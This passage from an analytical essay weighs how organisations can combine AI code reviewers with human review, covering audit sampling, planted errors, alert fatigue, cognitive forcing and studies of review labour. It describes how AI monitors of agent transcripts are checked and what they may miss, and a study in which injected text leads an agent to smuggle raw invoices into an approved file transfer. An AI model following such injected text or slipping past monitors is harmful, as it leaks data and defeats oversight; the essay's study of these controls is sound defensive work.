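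The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept AI support if it raised the rate by no more than 20%. The result narrowly met that test but doesn't establish that AI support reduced interval cancers. Sensitivity, here the share of all cancers that screening found, rose significantly, from 73.8% to 80.5%. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

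Interval cancers are an imperfect measure of missed cancers. Some weren't visible on the last mammogram and grew quickly afterward, while a slow cancer that a radiologist overlooks may not be found until the next screening. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Many of the other 65 may be cancers that a later screening would have found, and finding those early could help. Others might never have caused harm, and chance could account for some of the difference.

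*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, takes the favourable view because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. But the trial didn't measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, so it can't confirm that view.

### Why MASAI may have worked

MASAI changed both how many radiologists read each mammogram and how they read it. Radiologists could see the AI's risk score from the start, but they didn't see its marks on suspicious areas until they had nearly finished reading, so they could search the whole image first. The developers who began with an AI review, by contrast, mostly stayed near its comments.

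The researchers deliberately showed radiologists the scores. They hoped radiologists would be less ready to call women back after a low score, where cancer was rare, and less ready to dismiss a suspicious sign after a high one. Others have warned that this shift in judgment could lead radiologists to miss cancers in the low-risk group. Overall sensitivity rose, so any such misses didn't outweigh the gains, but that figure can't show whether radiologists missed more of the few cancers with low scores.

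Radiologists also often overruled the AI. They were told to call back women in the highest-risk 1.2% unless the finding was an obvious false positive, yet they called back only 38.9% of these women. Following every such flag would have added about 400 callbacks. The radiologists handled low-precision flags without ignoring them, though the flags were few and the readers were specialists, most of whom read over 5,000 mammograms a year.

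Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, suggests that most of MASAI's extra detection came from helping the radiologist rather than from the routing. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* notes that radiologists in ScreenTrustCAD couldn't see the AI's results. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a meta-analysis, reports that replacing one of two radiologists with AI in that trial raised detection by only 4%, compared with 29% in MASAI. The AI alone found 98% as many cancers as two radiologists. But the trials used different software and designs, so the comparison is only suggestive.

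Hernström and colleagues also suspect that radiologists improved with practice. The increase in detection was 20% in an analysis of the first 80,000 women and 29% in the full trial. Radiologists learned from later tests whether the women they called back had cancer, and this may have taught them when to trust the AI. But the two analyses share most of their participants and the margins of error are wide, so the difference between them could be due to chance.

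Meta could run a similar trial by randomly sending some eligible changes to people and letting RADAR land the rest, but it would need a great many changes. MASAI recorded about 175 interval cancers in 106,000 women. If one eligible change in 10,000 caused an incident, Meta would need about 1.75 million changes to see as many incidents. That would take ten weeks at RADAR's peak rate of 25,000 changes a day, and people would have to review half of the changes. The trial could probably be much smaller if it measured reverts instead, since they are likely to be more common than incidents.

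### Uncertainty and potential harm

The fact-checking experiments sent people the cases that the AI was unsure about. That works when every mistake costs about the same, but a wrong code change can cost anything from a minute to a company's data. Consider two changes:

| | Help page | Payment logic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a defect | 20% | 0.5% |
| Loss if it escapes | 1 hour | 1,000 hours |
| Average loss | 0.2 hours | 5 hours |
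| Average saving from a read that finds 70% of defects | 8 minutes | 3.5 hours |

The AI is much less certain about the help page change, so a rule based on uncertainty would send it to a person first. But that change isn't worth the 20 minutes it would take to read, while the payment change is easily worth reading.

Auto mode judges actions mostly by their potential harm. Its default rules cover actions that destroy data, weaken security, send information outside the organisation or affect other people's work. For some of these, the AI's confidence doesn't matter. For example, the classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

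RADAR combines the two approaches. It excludes some sensitive code regardless of score, and its risk model predicts incidents, so a change that is probably defective but harmless may still rank as safe. MASAI sorts only by the chance of cancer, which makes sense because a missed cancer is serious for any woman. Even its high-scoring mammograms mostly show no cancer, so the AI is generally least sure about the ones with the highest risk.

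A rule about harm is often easier to apply than a confidence score, because it is easier to see that a change touches payment code than to estimate whether it contains a defect. Whether the change touches payment code also doesn't depend on which agent wrote it or which reviewer checks it. But harm can be hard to recognise. An edit inside a project folder looks reversible, but if an automatic process deploys it within minutes, it may do damage before anyone thinks to undo it.

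Sending people everything that could do serious harm also produces many false alarms. If 100 changes touch payment code and one is defective, a person has to read 99 sound ones to find it. An organisation can reduce the reading by ranking changes by expected loss instead, or by limiting the harm a bad change can do. If a backup cuts the loss from a bad payment change from 1,000 hours to 20, reading a change saves about four minutes on average instead of 3.5 hours, and nobody needs to read these changes.

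## Checking approvals so that misses are found

People can safely leave approved changes unread only if the AI reviewer misses few serious defects. An organisation that reads only flagged changes cannot tell whether that is true. To find out, it has to check some approvals too, and the people checking have to stay attentive while finding almost nothing.

### What the flags leave out

In the example of 1,000 changes, people who read the 135 flagged changes can find at most 40 defects. They would see the same flags whether the AI reviewer had missed no defects or 100. Flag precision would be 30% either way, but the miss rate would be zero in the first case and 71% in the second. Some missed defects surface as bug reports or outages, but this can take months, and others are never found.

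To estimate how many defects the AI reviewer misses, the organisation picks approved changes at random and has a person check each one in full. Suppose the audit covers 300 approvals and finds three defects, or 1%. At that rate, all 865 approvals would contain about nine missed defects. The AI reviewer caught another 40, so it missed about nine of 49, or 18%. This estimate is rough, because three defects in 300 audits are consistent with a miss rate anywhere from about 4% to 38%.

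### How much a clean audit proves

Often an audit finds no defects at all. If a share *p* of approvals is defective, the chance that *n* random audits all come back clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest defect rate that the audit leaves plausible, with 95% confidence:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

| Clean audits | Defective share of approvals is below | Time at 20 minutes each |
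|---|---|---|
| 43 | 7% | 14 hours |
| 100 | 3% | 33 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 100 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 333 hours |

Forty-three clean audits are too few to show that the AI reviewer is doing anything useful. If it approved changes at random, 5% of its approvals would be defective, and all 43 audits would still be clean 11% of the time. Even after 300 clean audits, the 865 approvals could still include nearly nine missed defects, more than one in six of all the defects.

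These figures also hold only if auditors find every defect. If auditors find only 70% of defects, 300 clean audits show that the defect rate is below about 1.4%, not 1%.

Small audits are better at detecting widespread problems than rare ones. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose a different kind of audit, in which researchers explain AI-assisted work to an independent auditor without help from an AI, but the same arithmetic applies. If 10% of projects would fail, 22 random audits have a 90% chance of including at least one failure, and 44 have a 99% chance. So an organisation that can do only a few dozen audits will probably notice widespread failures, but it can't show that nearly all its approvals are sound.

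### Auditing some approvals more than others

It makes sense to audit more heavily where the AI reviewer is less confident or a defect would do more harm, but the organisation then has to correct for the uneven sampling. Suppose it has ten batches like the one in the example, and audits one in 15 of the approvals that the AI scored at 0.1% and one in five of those scored at 1%.

| AI's stated chance of a defect | Approved | Audited | Defects found | Changes each audit stands for | Estimated defects |
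|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6,000 | 400 | 2 | 15 | 30 |
| 1% | 2,650 | 530 | 14 | 5 | 70 |
| Total | 8,650 | 930 | 16 | | 100 |

Dividing the 16 defects by the 930 changes audited gives a defect rate of 1.7%, which is too high because the audit favoured riskier changes. Counting each defect 15 or five times, depending on its group, gives 100 defects in 8,650 changes, or 1.2%. An even sample of 930 would have found only about 11 defects, so favouring riskier changes also finds more defects for the same effort.

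The same method works for harm. A team could audit a third of the approved changes to payment logic and a fiftieth of those to help pages. But every approved change needs a known, nonzero chance of selection. If nobody ever audits help pages, reweighting can't recover their defect rate. Light sampling also makes the estimate less stable, since one more defect in the 0.1% group would add 15 to the total. Bodkin and colleagues would let auditors follow their suspicions but reserve part of the audit budget for random or stratified selection, so that trends remain meaningful.

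Random audits are of little use when the problem is extremely rare. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI monitors at Anthropic flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and that people review about 50 of them. Because all 50 were flagged, they don't show what the monitors miss. If people instead read 50 random unflagged transcripts a week and found nothing wrong for a year, they could conclude only that fewer than about 0.12% were bad. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that there are at least 50 million transcripts a week, so nearly 60,000 of them could still be bad.

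### Planted errors

An organisation that can't wait for rare defects to turn up can plant some. Airports do this with threat image projection, software that inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The screener learns afterwards that the threat was fictitious. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that under EU rules, screeners at many airports must retrain and pass a test before they resume work if they find too few planted threats. Screeners at the European airport they studied found 88% of the planted threats.

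Planted threats may also help people find real ones, because people miss fewer targets when targets seem more common. The best evidence comes from *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, in which students searched for a rare T or O among similar-looking letters. In one experiment, 81 students found 68.7% of the real targets without planted targets and 74.4% when the researchers mixed in displays that contained them. False alarms stayed below 2%.

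However, in another of the experiments, when every planted target was the same letter, students got no better at finding the other letter. If code review works the same way, planting changes that lack input checks would help developers find missing input checks but not wrongly calculated refunds. The method also adds a lot of work. One display in four was planted, and at that rate a developer who reads 30 real changes a day would also have to read ten fake ones.

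Other experiments suggest that planted errors work partly by making people more willing to object. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* simulated mammography with blurred discs and added enough planted targets to raise their frequency from 4% to 44%. Correct detections and false alarms both rose compared with having two people read each image, which took about the same total work. The researchers found no convincing improvement in people's ability to tell targets from harmless discs. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven methods that Wolfe and colleagues tried for improving the detection of rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and these also raised false alarms.

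That could be a bad trade for approved changes. If planted errors raised detection by 5.7 points, as they did in the letter search, people who read all 865 approvals would find about 0.6 more of the ten defects. Every extra percentage point of false alarms would lead them to reject about nine more sound changes.

Planted errors must also look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 professional screeners rate 600 planted images, deliberately including extra images that screeners had missed. After correcting for this, they found that about 34% showed a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners who learn to spot the fakes may get high scores without getting better at finding weapons. In code, a planted defect would have to resemble the agent's own mistakes, and someone would have to remove it before the change took effect.

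Planted errors can be used to measure how well review works, even if they don't keep people alert. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws throughout agents' work and counting those that get past both the AI monitors and the people who back them up. They say that companies have tested the monitors this way, but that nobody has run or published a comparable test of the people. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands is close, but the people it tested were reviewing in place of an AI, not as a backup to one.

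Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, advise counting false alarms as well as misses, since a person who rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score. They also recommend testing people with and without the AI, because people may lose skill if they seldom work without it. They cite an observational study of colonoscopy in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. Other changes at the clinics could explain some of that fall. Tests with planted errors measure only how well people detect the kinds of defect that someone thought to plant.

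### Judging before seeing the verdict

Seeing an approval first may influence how a person judges the change. Cognitive forcing designs make people think before they can accept an AI's answer. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) describes an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people, depending on the version, had to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation, wait for it, or choose whether to see it. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

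Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions with 373 participants, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. The designs did particularly badly with people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may need help most.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested the version closest to agent output. In the study, 214 people completed writing tasks with an AI that produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, each participant answered questions about the plan's unstated assumptions, questions about what would happen if a key step changed, both sets, or neither. The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without making the task more mentally demanding. Asking both sets may have been no better,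 or even worse. Participants thought the questions about changing a step were more helpful, so developers' preferences may be a poor guide to which design to use.

In code review, the main drawback of judging each change before seeing the AI's verdict is that the AI saves no reading. At 20 minutes each, 1,000 changes take a person about 333 hours. The method suits audits better because the auditor has to read the whole change anyway. Mixing some flagged changes into the audit and hiding every verdict would keep the auditor from assuming that each change is sound. Showing the AI's marks only late in the reading, as in MASAI, is a compromise that takes less work.

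### Rotating reviewers

Yu and colleagues found that people approved more agent-written pull requests as they gained experience. They recommend rotating reviewers so that nobody handles too large a share, and suggest a second check when one person approves a long run of changes. They based both ideas on observations of how people review agents' work, and didn't test whether either one finds more defects.

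In their data, approval rates among people who reviewed several agents rose by 9.8 percentage points for Copilot, 9.4 for Codex and 8.7 for Devin. These similar rises may mean that the habit carries over from one agent to another, although the comparison is small and the rate fell for a fourth agent, Cursor, which had only ten reviewers. If the habit carries over, moving reviewers between agents won't help much, and a period of other work might be better.

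Rotation can also send changes to people who don't know the code and may be worse at judging it. A long run of approvals is weak evidence of carelessness. When 98.8% of changes are sound, a perfect reviewer has a 56% chance of approving 50 in a row. A long run is therefore a good enough reason to audit the approvals, but not to reprimand the reviewer.

### Fewer, larger approvals

Planted errors, forced judgments and rotation are all meant to make people check more carefully. Another approach is to change what people approve, for example by asking them to approve whole plans. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single prompts.

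Checking too seldom has its own cost, because an agent may build on an early mistake for many steps. Suppose a check takes time *c*, each step takes time *s*, and each step has a chance *e* of going wrong. Checking every *k* steps costs *c*/*k* per step. A mistake wastes about half the steps between checks, which costs *eks*/2 per step on average. The total is lowest when

*k* = √(2*c* / *es*)

With one-minute checks, 30-second steps and a 5% error rate, the best interval between checks is about nine steps. With a 0.5% error rate, the best interval is about 28 steps. Better agents therefore need less frequent checks, but this simple formula assumes that every check finds the mistake and that the agent can redo the work. A deleted database may be impossible to restore, so an action like that needs a check beforehand, regardless of the calculated interval.

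*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) tested a fuller model of this trade-off on agents' tasks. Forty-eight people supervised agents and repaired their mistakes, either with checks along the way or with one check at the end. Checking along the way cut completion time by 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 preferred it. The agents were much less reliable than current ones, so the best number of checks is probably lower now. The time saved also doesn't show that people overlooked fewer mistakes.

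A larger unit of approval still fails if it hides information the reviewer needs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent send an auditor only summary totals. Malicious text in a document leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, so nothing in the request shows that the file contains raw invoices.

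The study tested four ways of presenting such requests to 80 people, who each made 12 decisions. Half the requests were unsafe. The fullest version stated the consequence (for example, that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows) and linked it to the evidence.

| What people saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
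| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The action, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The further gain from organising them was 7.9 points after adjustment, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests whether they saw the log or the consequence view.

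The consequence view would help less if unsafe requests were rare. Suppose ten in 1,000 requests are unsafe and people respond as they did in the experiment. People shown the consequence view would stop about three more unsafe actions than people shown a short description, but they would also refuse about 58 more safe ones and spend nearly five more hours deciding. That could be worthwhile for payments or private data, but hardly for routine file edits. People might also pay less attention after hundreds of safe requests, which a session of 12 decisions can't show.

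The consequence statement can be wrong. It was always correct in the experiment, but when Hossain and colleagues tested the monitoring software that would have to produce it, the software detected 107 of 120 violations. A reassuring but false statement could lead its reader into the same automation bias that the design tries to prevent.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets human oversight requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions. Most AI code review would probably fall outside that class. As Gan and Gan summarise it, Article 14 requires designers to make effective human oversight possible, including by enabling overseers to be aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

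Awareness is a modest requirement, given the evidence that training and instructions don't eliminate automation bias. An organisation could warn its overseers about the bias without measuring how many errors they miss. Gan and Gan point out that the Act doesn't specify how overseers should keep their competence when an AI does the routine work, or how anyone should verify that competence. Audit samples and planted errors could provide evidence of it.

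These obligations don't apply yet because an amending law published in July 2026 postponed them (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026), they will apply to standalone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028.

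## When the combination saves human effort

An AI reviewer saves people time, but they spend some of it on audits, planted errors, false flags, and keeping confidence scores accurate. The combination saves effort only if these tasks take less time than the reviewer saves.

### Adding up the time

With an AI reviewer in place, the human time for a batch of changes is

(flagged changes × time on each) + (approved changes × time on each) + audits + labelling and upkeep + rework

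The arrangement saves effort overall if

human time without the AI reviewer − human time with it > (extra escaped defects) × (loss from each)

If fewer defects escape than before, the right-hand side is negative, and the AI reviewer can be worthwhile even if people spend slightly longer on review.

Labelling can take a lot of human time. An organisation that wants to recalibrate its AI reviewer on 1,000 changes can take labels from the human reviews it would have done anyway, but one review finds only about 70% of defects. A second independent review would raise that to 91% and take another 333 hours at 20 minutes per change. Some of that work has to be repeated whenever the organisation changes the agent, the AI reviewer or the prompt.

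Rework is the time people or agents spend "repairing" sound changes. False flags cause some of it, but so do people who review without AI. If these reviewers reject 5% of the 950 sound changes, as in the escalation example, that is about 48 changes. Someone who reads only flagged changes and a small audit sample sees far fewer sound changes, and would have to reject about half of the 95 false alarms to cause as much rework.

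### Four ways to use the same verdicts

In the earlier example, 1,000 changes contained 50 defects, and the AI flagged 135 changes and approved 865. An ordinary read takes 20 minutes and finds 70% of defects. Suppose a flagged change takes 25 minutes, because the person must check the AI's comment against the code, but the flag helps them find 90% of the defects. A five-minute skim of an approved change finds only 10%.

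| What people read | Human time | Defects caught | Defects that escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, with no AI reviewer | 333 hours | 35 | 15 |
| Everything carefully, after seeing the verdict | 345 hours | 43 | 7 |
| Flagged changes carefully, approved ones in a skim | 128 hours | 37 | 13 |
| Flagged changes, plus a 5% audit of approvals | 71 hours | about 36 | about 14 |

Reading everything carefully after the verdict saves no time, which fits Tufano and colleagues' finding that automatic reviews didn't make developers faster. But it catches eight more defects in 11 extra hours, about 1.4 hours per defect, which is well worth the time for most software.

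Reading only the flagged changes and a 5% audit sample cuts human time by 79% and catches about as many defects as human review alone. Carefully reading all the approvals as well is worthwhile only when the loss exceeds the 41-hour break-even point calculated earlier.

Skimming the approvals is never the best choice on these assumptions. It takes 58 hours longer than the audit and catches less than one additional defect. People who skim approved changes would do better to read one in 20 properly, which would also let their organisation estimate the AI reviewer's miss rate.

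That conclusion depends on the 10% figure. At the 30% used in the earlier break-even example, skimming was the best choice for a middle range of losses. The 10% figure is a guess meant to account for how rare defects are among approvals and for the effect of seeing an approval first.

The table also leaves out the AI reviewer's fee. Anthropic puts the average cost of a review at $15 to $25, so 1,000 reviews cost $15,000 to $25,000. Reading only flagged changes and an audit sample saves 263 hours, so the organisation pays $57 to $95 for each hour saved. The fee is too large to ignore, although small changes probably cost less than average to review and cheaper products exist.

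### Where the answer flips

Ignoring the audit, people who read only flagged changes catch at least as many defects as people who read everything if

(1 − miss rate) × (share of flagged defects that people find) ≥ (share of defects that people find unaided)

In the example, the left side is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and the right side is 0.70, so the margin is thin. The table compares people alone with people who read flagged changes and a 5% audit sample, varying one or two assumptions at a time.

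| Changed assumption | Hours saved | Caught by people alone | Caught with flags and audit | Worthwhile if each extra escape costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 263 | 35 | 36.4 | no limit |
| 1% of changes are defective | 274 | 7 | 7.3 | no limit |
| 20% of changes are defective | 221 | 140 | 145.4 | no limit |
| The AI misses 10% of defects | 261 | 35 | 40.7 | no limit |
| The AI misses 40% of defects | 267 | 35 | 27.7 | 37 hours |
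| People find 60% of flagged defects | 263 | 35 | 24.4 | 25 hours |
| The same, with 1% defective | 274 | 7 | 4.9 | 129 hours |
| The same, with 20% defective | 221 | 140 | 97.4 | 5 hours |

Alert fatigue does the most damage. If people who have seen too many false alarms find only 60% of flagged defects, about 11 more defects escape than if people had read everything. The 263 hours saved outweigh this only if each extra escaped defect creates less than about 25 hours of work. Tired readers may also spend less time on each flag, but cutting that time from 25 minutes to ten would raise the limit only to about 28 hours.

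The base rate affects both arrangements equally, so it doesn't change which one catches more defects, but it does change how many defects escape because of a weakness. As agents improve and fewer changes are defective, alert fatigue becomes more likely but lets fewer extra defects through. When only 1% of changes are defective, flag precision is 7.5%, which gives people more reason to stop taking flags seriously, but only about two extra defects escape if they do.

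The answer reverses when the AI reviewer's miss rate rises above about 23%, only slightly above the 20% in the example. The audit of 300 approvals in the previous section was too small to distinguish between these rates, since its results were consistent with any miss rate from about 4% to 38%. At a 5% audit rate, an organisation would need about 7,000 changes to audit even 300 approvals.

Errors that the agent and the AI reviewer share can push the miss rate over the limit. An AI reviewer that misses 20% of the defects made by a model from another family might miss 40% of those made by a model from its own. Errors that the AI reviewer and the auditors share are harder to deal with because they hide the problem. Suppose the AI reviewer misses 20 of the 50 defects, and auditors recognise only 40% of those. The audit would then find about eight missed defects alongside the 30 that the AI caught,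 so the miss rate would appear to be 21% when it was really 40%.

A high flag rate can eliminate the time saving. If a flagged change takes 25 minutes and an ordinary one takes 20, the saving disappears once the AI reviewer flags about 79% of changes. That could happen to an organisation that counts every comment as a flag, since Anthropic's AI reviewer found something in 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines.

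The comparison also assumes that people would otherwise spend 20 minutes reading each change. If they instead spent five minutes skimming each change and found 30% of defects, they would spend 83 hours and catch 15. Reading only flagged changes and an audit sample would save them about 13 hours and catch 21 more defects. Where people already rush, an AI reviewer may improve detection a great deal while saving little time.

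### Review time at firms that use coding agents

Studies have measured savings on particular tasks, such as fact-checking with GPT-4o and mammography in the MASAI trial. For software firms as a whole, the best evidence points to more time spent on review. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses an engineering analytics company's records of coding, task tracking and meetings. It compares firms before and after they adopted AI coding tools, making use of differences in when they adopted them. In the August 2026 version, which covers 718 firms, coding agents raised the number of pull requests by 23%. Finished work, measured by resolved tasks, did not rise significantly, and the estimates ruled out a rise of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton attribute the gap to reviews, which took longer, drew more comments and led to revisions more often.

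They updated the paper in November with data through August 2026. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, gives the new estimates:

| After a firm adopts coding agents | Change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Wait before a reviewer starts | +59.9% |
| Time in active review | +58.5% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Labour spent on review | +43.4% |
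| Labour spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Resolved tasks | +13.7% (borderline significance) |

The rise in resolved tasks is larger than the August version had ruled out, so the effect on finished work is still uncertain.

Chen and Stratton estimate that total review work rose 43.4%, which is a more useful measure of effort than the 58.5% increase in the time each pull request spends in active review. That time probably includes hours when the reviewer is waiting for the author to respond. If each review had taken 58.5% more work, a 35.7% increase in pull requests would have more than doubled total review work. On the labour estimates, engineers save time overall if they used to spend less than about half as long reviewing as coding. Someone who spent ten hours a week coding and three reviewing would spend about 2.3 fewer hours coding and 1.3 more hours reviewing.

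The paper measures what happened when firms adopted agents that write code, so it doesn't isolate the effect of AI reviewers. But 79.1% of the firms had also adopted AI review tools, and people still did most of the reviewing. The tools may have limited the growth in review labour, but they evidently did not prevent it.

Some of the extra labour seems to have been useful. Bug reports per developer didn't change significantly after adoption, although there was more code and more of it needed revision. Woodruff had argued that most teams rubber-stamp the flood of AI-written code, but withdrew the claim days later after reading the paper. Woodruff also notes that firms that pay for engineering analytics may be more disciplined than most, and that the paper has no data on outages.

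At one company, review looks more like rubber-stamping. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a business software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average developer was opening 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5-fold.

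| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| An AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| A human approval with no comment | about 50% | about 50% |

People reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before, even though the share they reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, because the total grew 3.1-fold. They mostly approved them without comment, and the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The falling share is therefore not evidence that the AI reviewers saved people work.

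The share of pull requests that developers later reverted stayed about the same, which is some evidence that unread changes did no obvious damage. But reverts don't include defects that nobody has noticed, and He and colleagues had no data on incidents. Even at a steady revert rate, the number of bad changes can still grow as output grows.

Something other than AI reviewers or agents may explain the lighter reviews. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers before and after agents arrived in their projects. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but they also did so in projects with no agent activity.

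Other figures on review time vary so much that they are hard to use. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites Faros AI data on 22,000 developers. As teams moved from low to high AI use, the median review time rose 441.5% but the average only about doubled, so long reviews can't have lengthened nearly as much as typical ones. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster than people's, though the difference was small or negligible.

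Developers think that AI review helps. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 68% said it had made their reviewing faster, 11% said it had made it slower, and 78% said it had improved the quality. Yet those who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, perhaps because the busiest reviewers are the most likely to try it. The survey didn't time anyone, so people's impressions of their own speed may be wrong. In addition, 56% said that reviewing drained them more than it had before AI-assisted coding, while 24% disagreed.

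### Savings that turn into more output

If agents can write more changes whenever people have time to review them, a faster review process may save no hours. In the example, people who read everything spend 333 hours on 1,000 changes. If they switch to reading flagged changes and an audit sample, they can cover about 4,700 changes in the same 333 hours. Each change is slightly less likely to contain an escaped defect, but the total rises from 15 escaped defects to about 64.

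With the 3.1-fold growth that He and colleagues recorded, people would spend 219 hours and let through about 42 defects. They would still save a third of their time, but nearly three times as many defects would escape. To keep escaped defects at 15, the organisation would have to cut them from about 1.4% of changes to 0.5%.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the value of the additional changes, which few organisations know. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) describes an organisation where AI-generated code rose from about four million lines a year to a projected 15 million a month, and an interviewee there had no way to put a monetary value on it. Developers who look faster may also be creating review and maintenance work for others, according to the same study.

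The value seems to grow much more slowly than the amount of code. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) estimates that successive generations of AI tools have together raised coding activity by 180%, the number of projects by 50%, and releases by 30%. In four major app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately but total usage didn't. The paper attributes the gap to human bottlenecks along the way, and estimates an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, where zero would mean that neither could replace the other at all.

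A standard production formula shows how restrictive 0.25 is. If AI effort *A* and human effort *H* both start at 1 and matter equally, output is

*Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling *A* while *H* stays the same raises output by 21%. Even unlimited AI effort would raise it by no more than 26%, because human effort would still limit output. These figures assume equal weights, chosen for illustration, and an AI reviewer that could replace human review would change the elasticity.

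In Chen and Stratton's November estimates, review labour rose 43.4% while resolved tasks rose 13.7%. Each resolved task took about 26% more review labour and 32% less coding labour, so reviewing made up a larger share of the work.

That gives firms a strong incentive to speed up review. Woodruff reports that Chen and Stratton's model predicts software output will rise 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its current pace, and 341.4% if it speeds up as much as coding does. A firm could speed up review by making changes easier to read or by letting an AI reviewer approve more of them. Both shorten the time to approval, so that measure can't show whether people have stopped finding defects.

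Most developers also don't want to do more review. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) cites research in which developers said they would ideally spend about 7% of their time on review. An organisation that wants its AI reviewer to save people time may have to limit how many changes agents submit, and measure the hours people spend on review as well as the number of changes they merge.

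### What people learn from reading code

Houck argues that teams use human review not only to find defects but also to share knowledge, build joint ownership of the code and teach junior engineers. Even Meta's RADAR team cautions that this knowledge sharing could suffer as automation expands.

Developers already report that review has lost some of its value for mentoring and learning. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 62% agreed that reviewing now feels less like mentoring, and 19% disagreed. Half said it had become less useful for learning new ways to code, and 28% disagreed. For keeping up with the codebase, 43% said it had become less useful and 38% disagreed, which was not a significant difference. The questions were about the effects of AI-assisted coding in general, not AI review specifically. One interviewee described relaying comments to a model instead of training engineers, which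 would happen whether or not an AI reviewed the code.

In the example, people read only the flagged changes and a 5% audit sample, about 178 of the 1,000 changes. Leaving the other 822 unread saves 263 hours, or about 19 minutes per change. The learning they lose would cancel that saving only if the average unread change would have taught someone something worth 19 minutes of work. That seems unlikely for a formatting fix, but plausible for a new design that the whole team will build on.

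An organisation could therefore keep much of the benefit by having people review some changes chosen for what they teach, separately from the random audit. It would have to count those reviews as training, because a newcomer may find few defects. Newman and colleagues also found that 71% of developers had shifted towards reviewing higher-level matters such as design and intent. People probably learn most from changes that raise such matters, and an AI reviewer may not flag those changes.

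Lost knowledge of the code could eventually weaken defect detection too. At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of reviews, and developers build some of that knowledge by reading changes that turn out to be fine. If most of those changes go unread, the people who receive the flags will gradually know less about the surrounding code. In the example, a drop in their detection rate on flagged defects from 90% to below about 87% would be enough for them to catch fewer defects than people who had kept reading everything.
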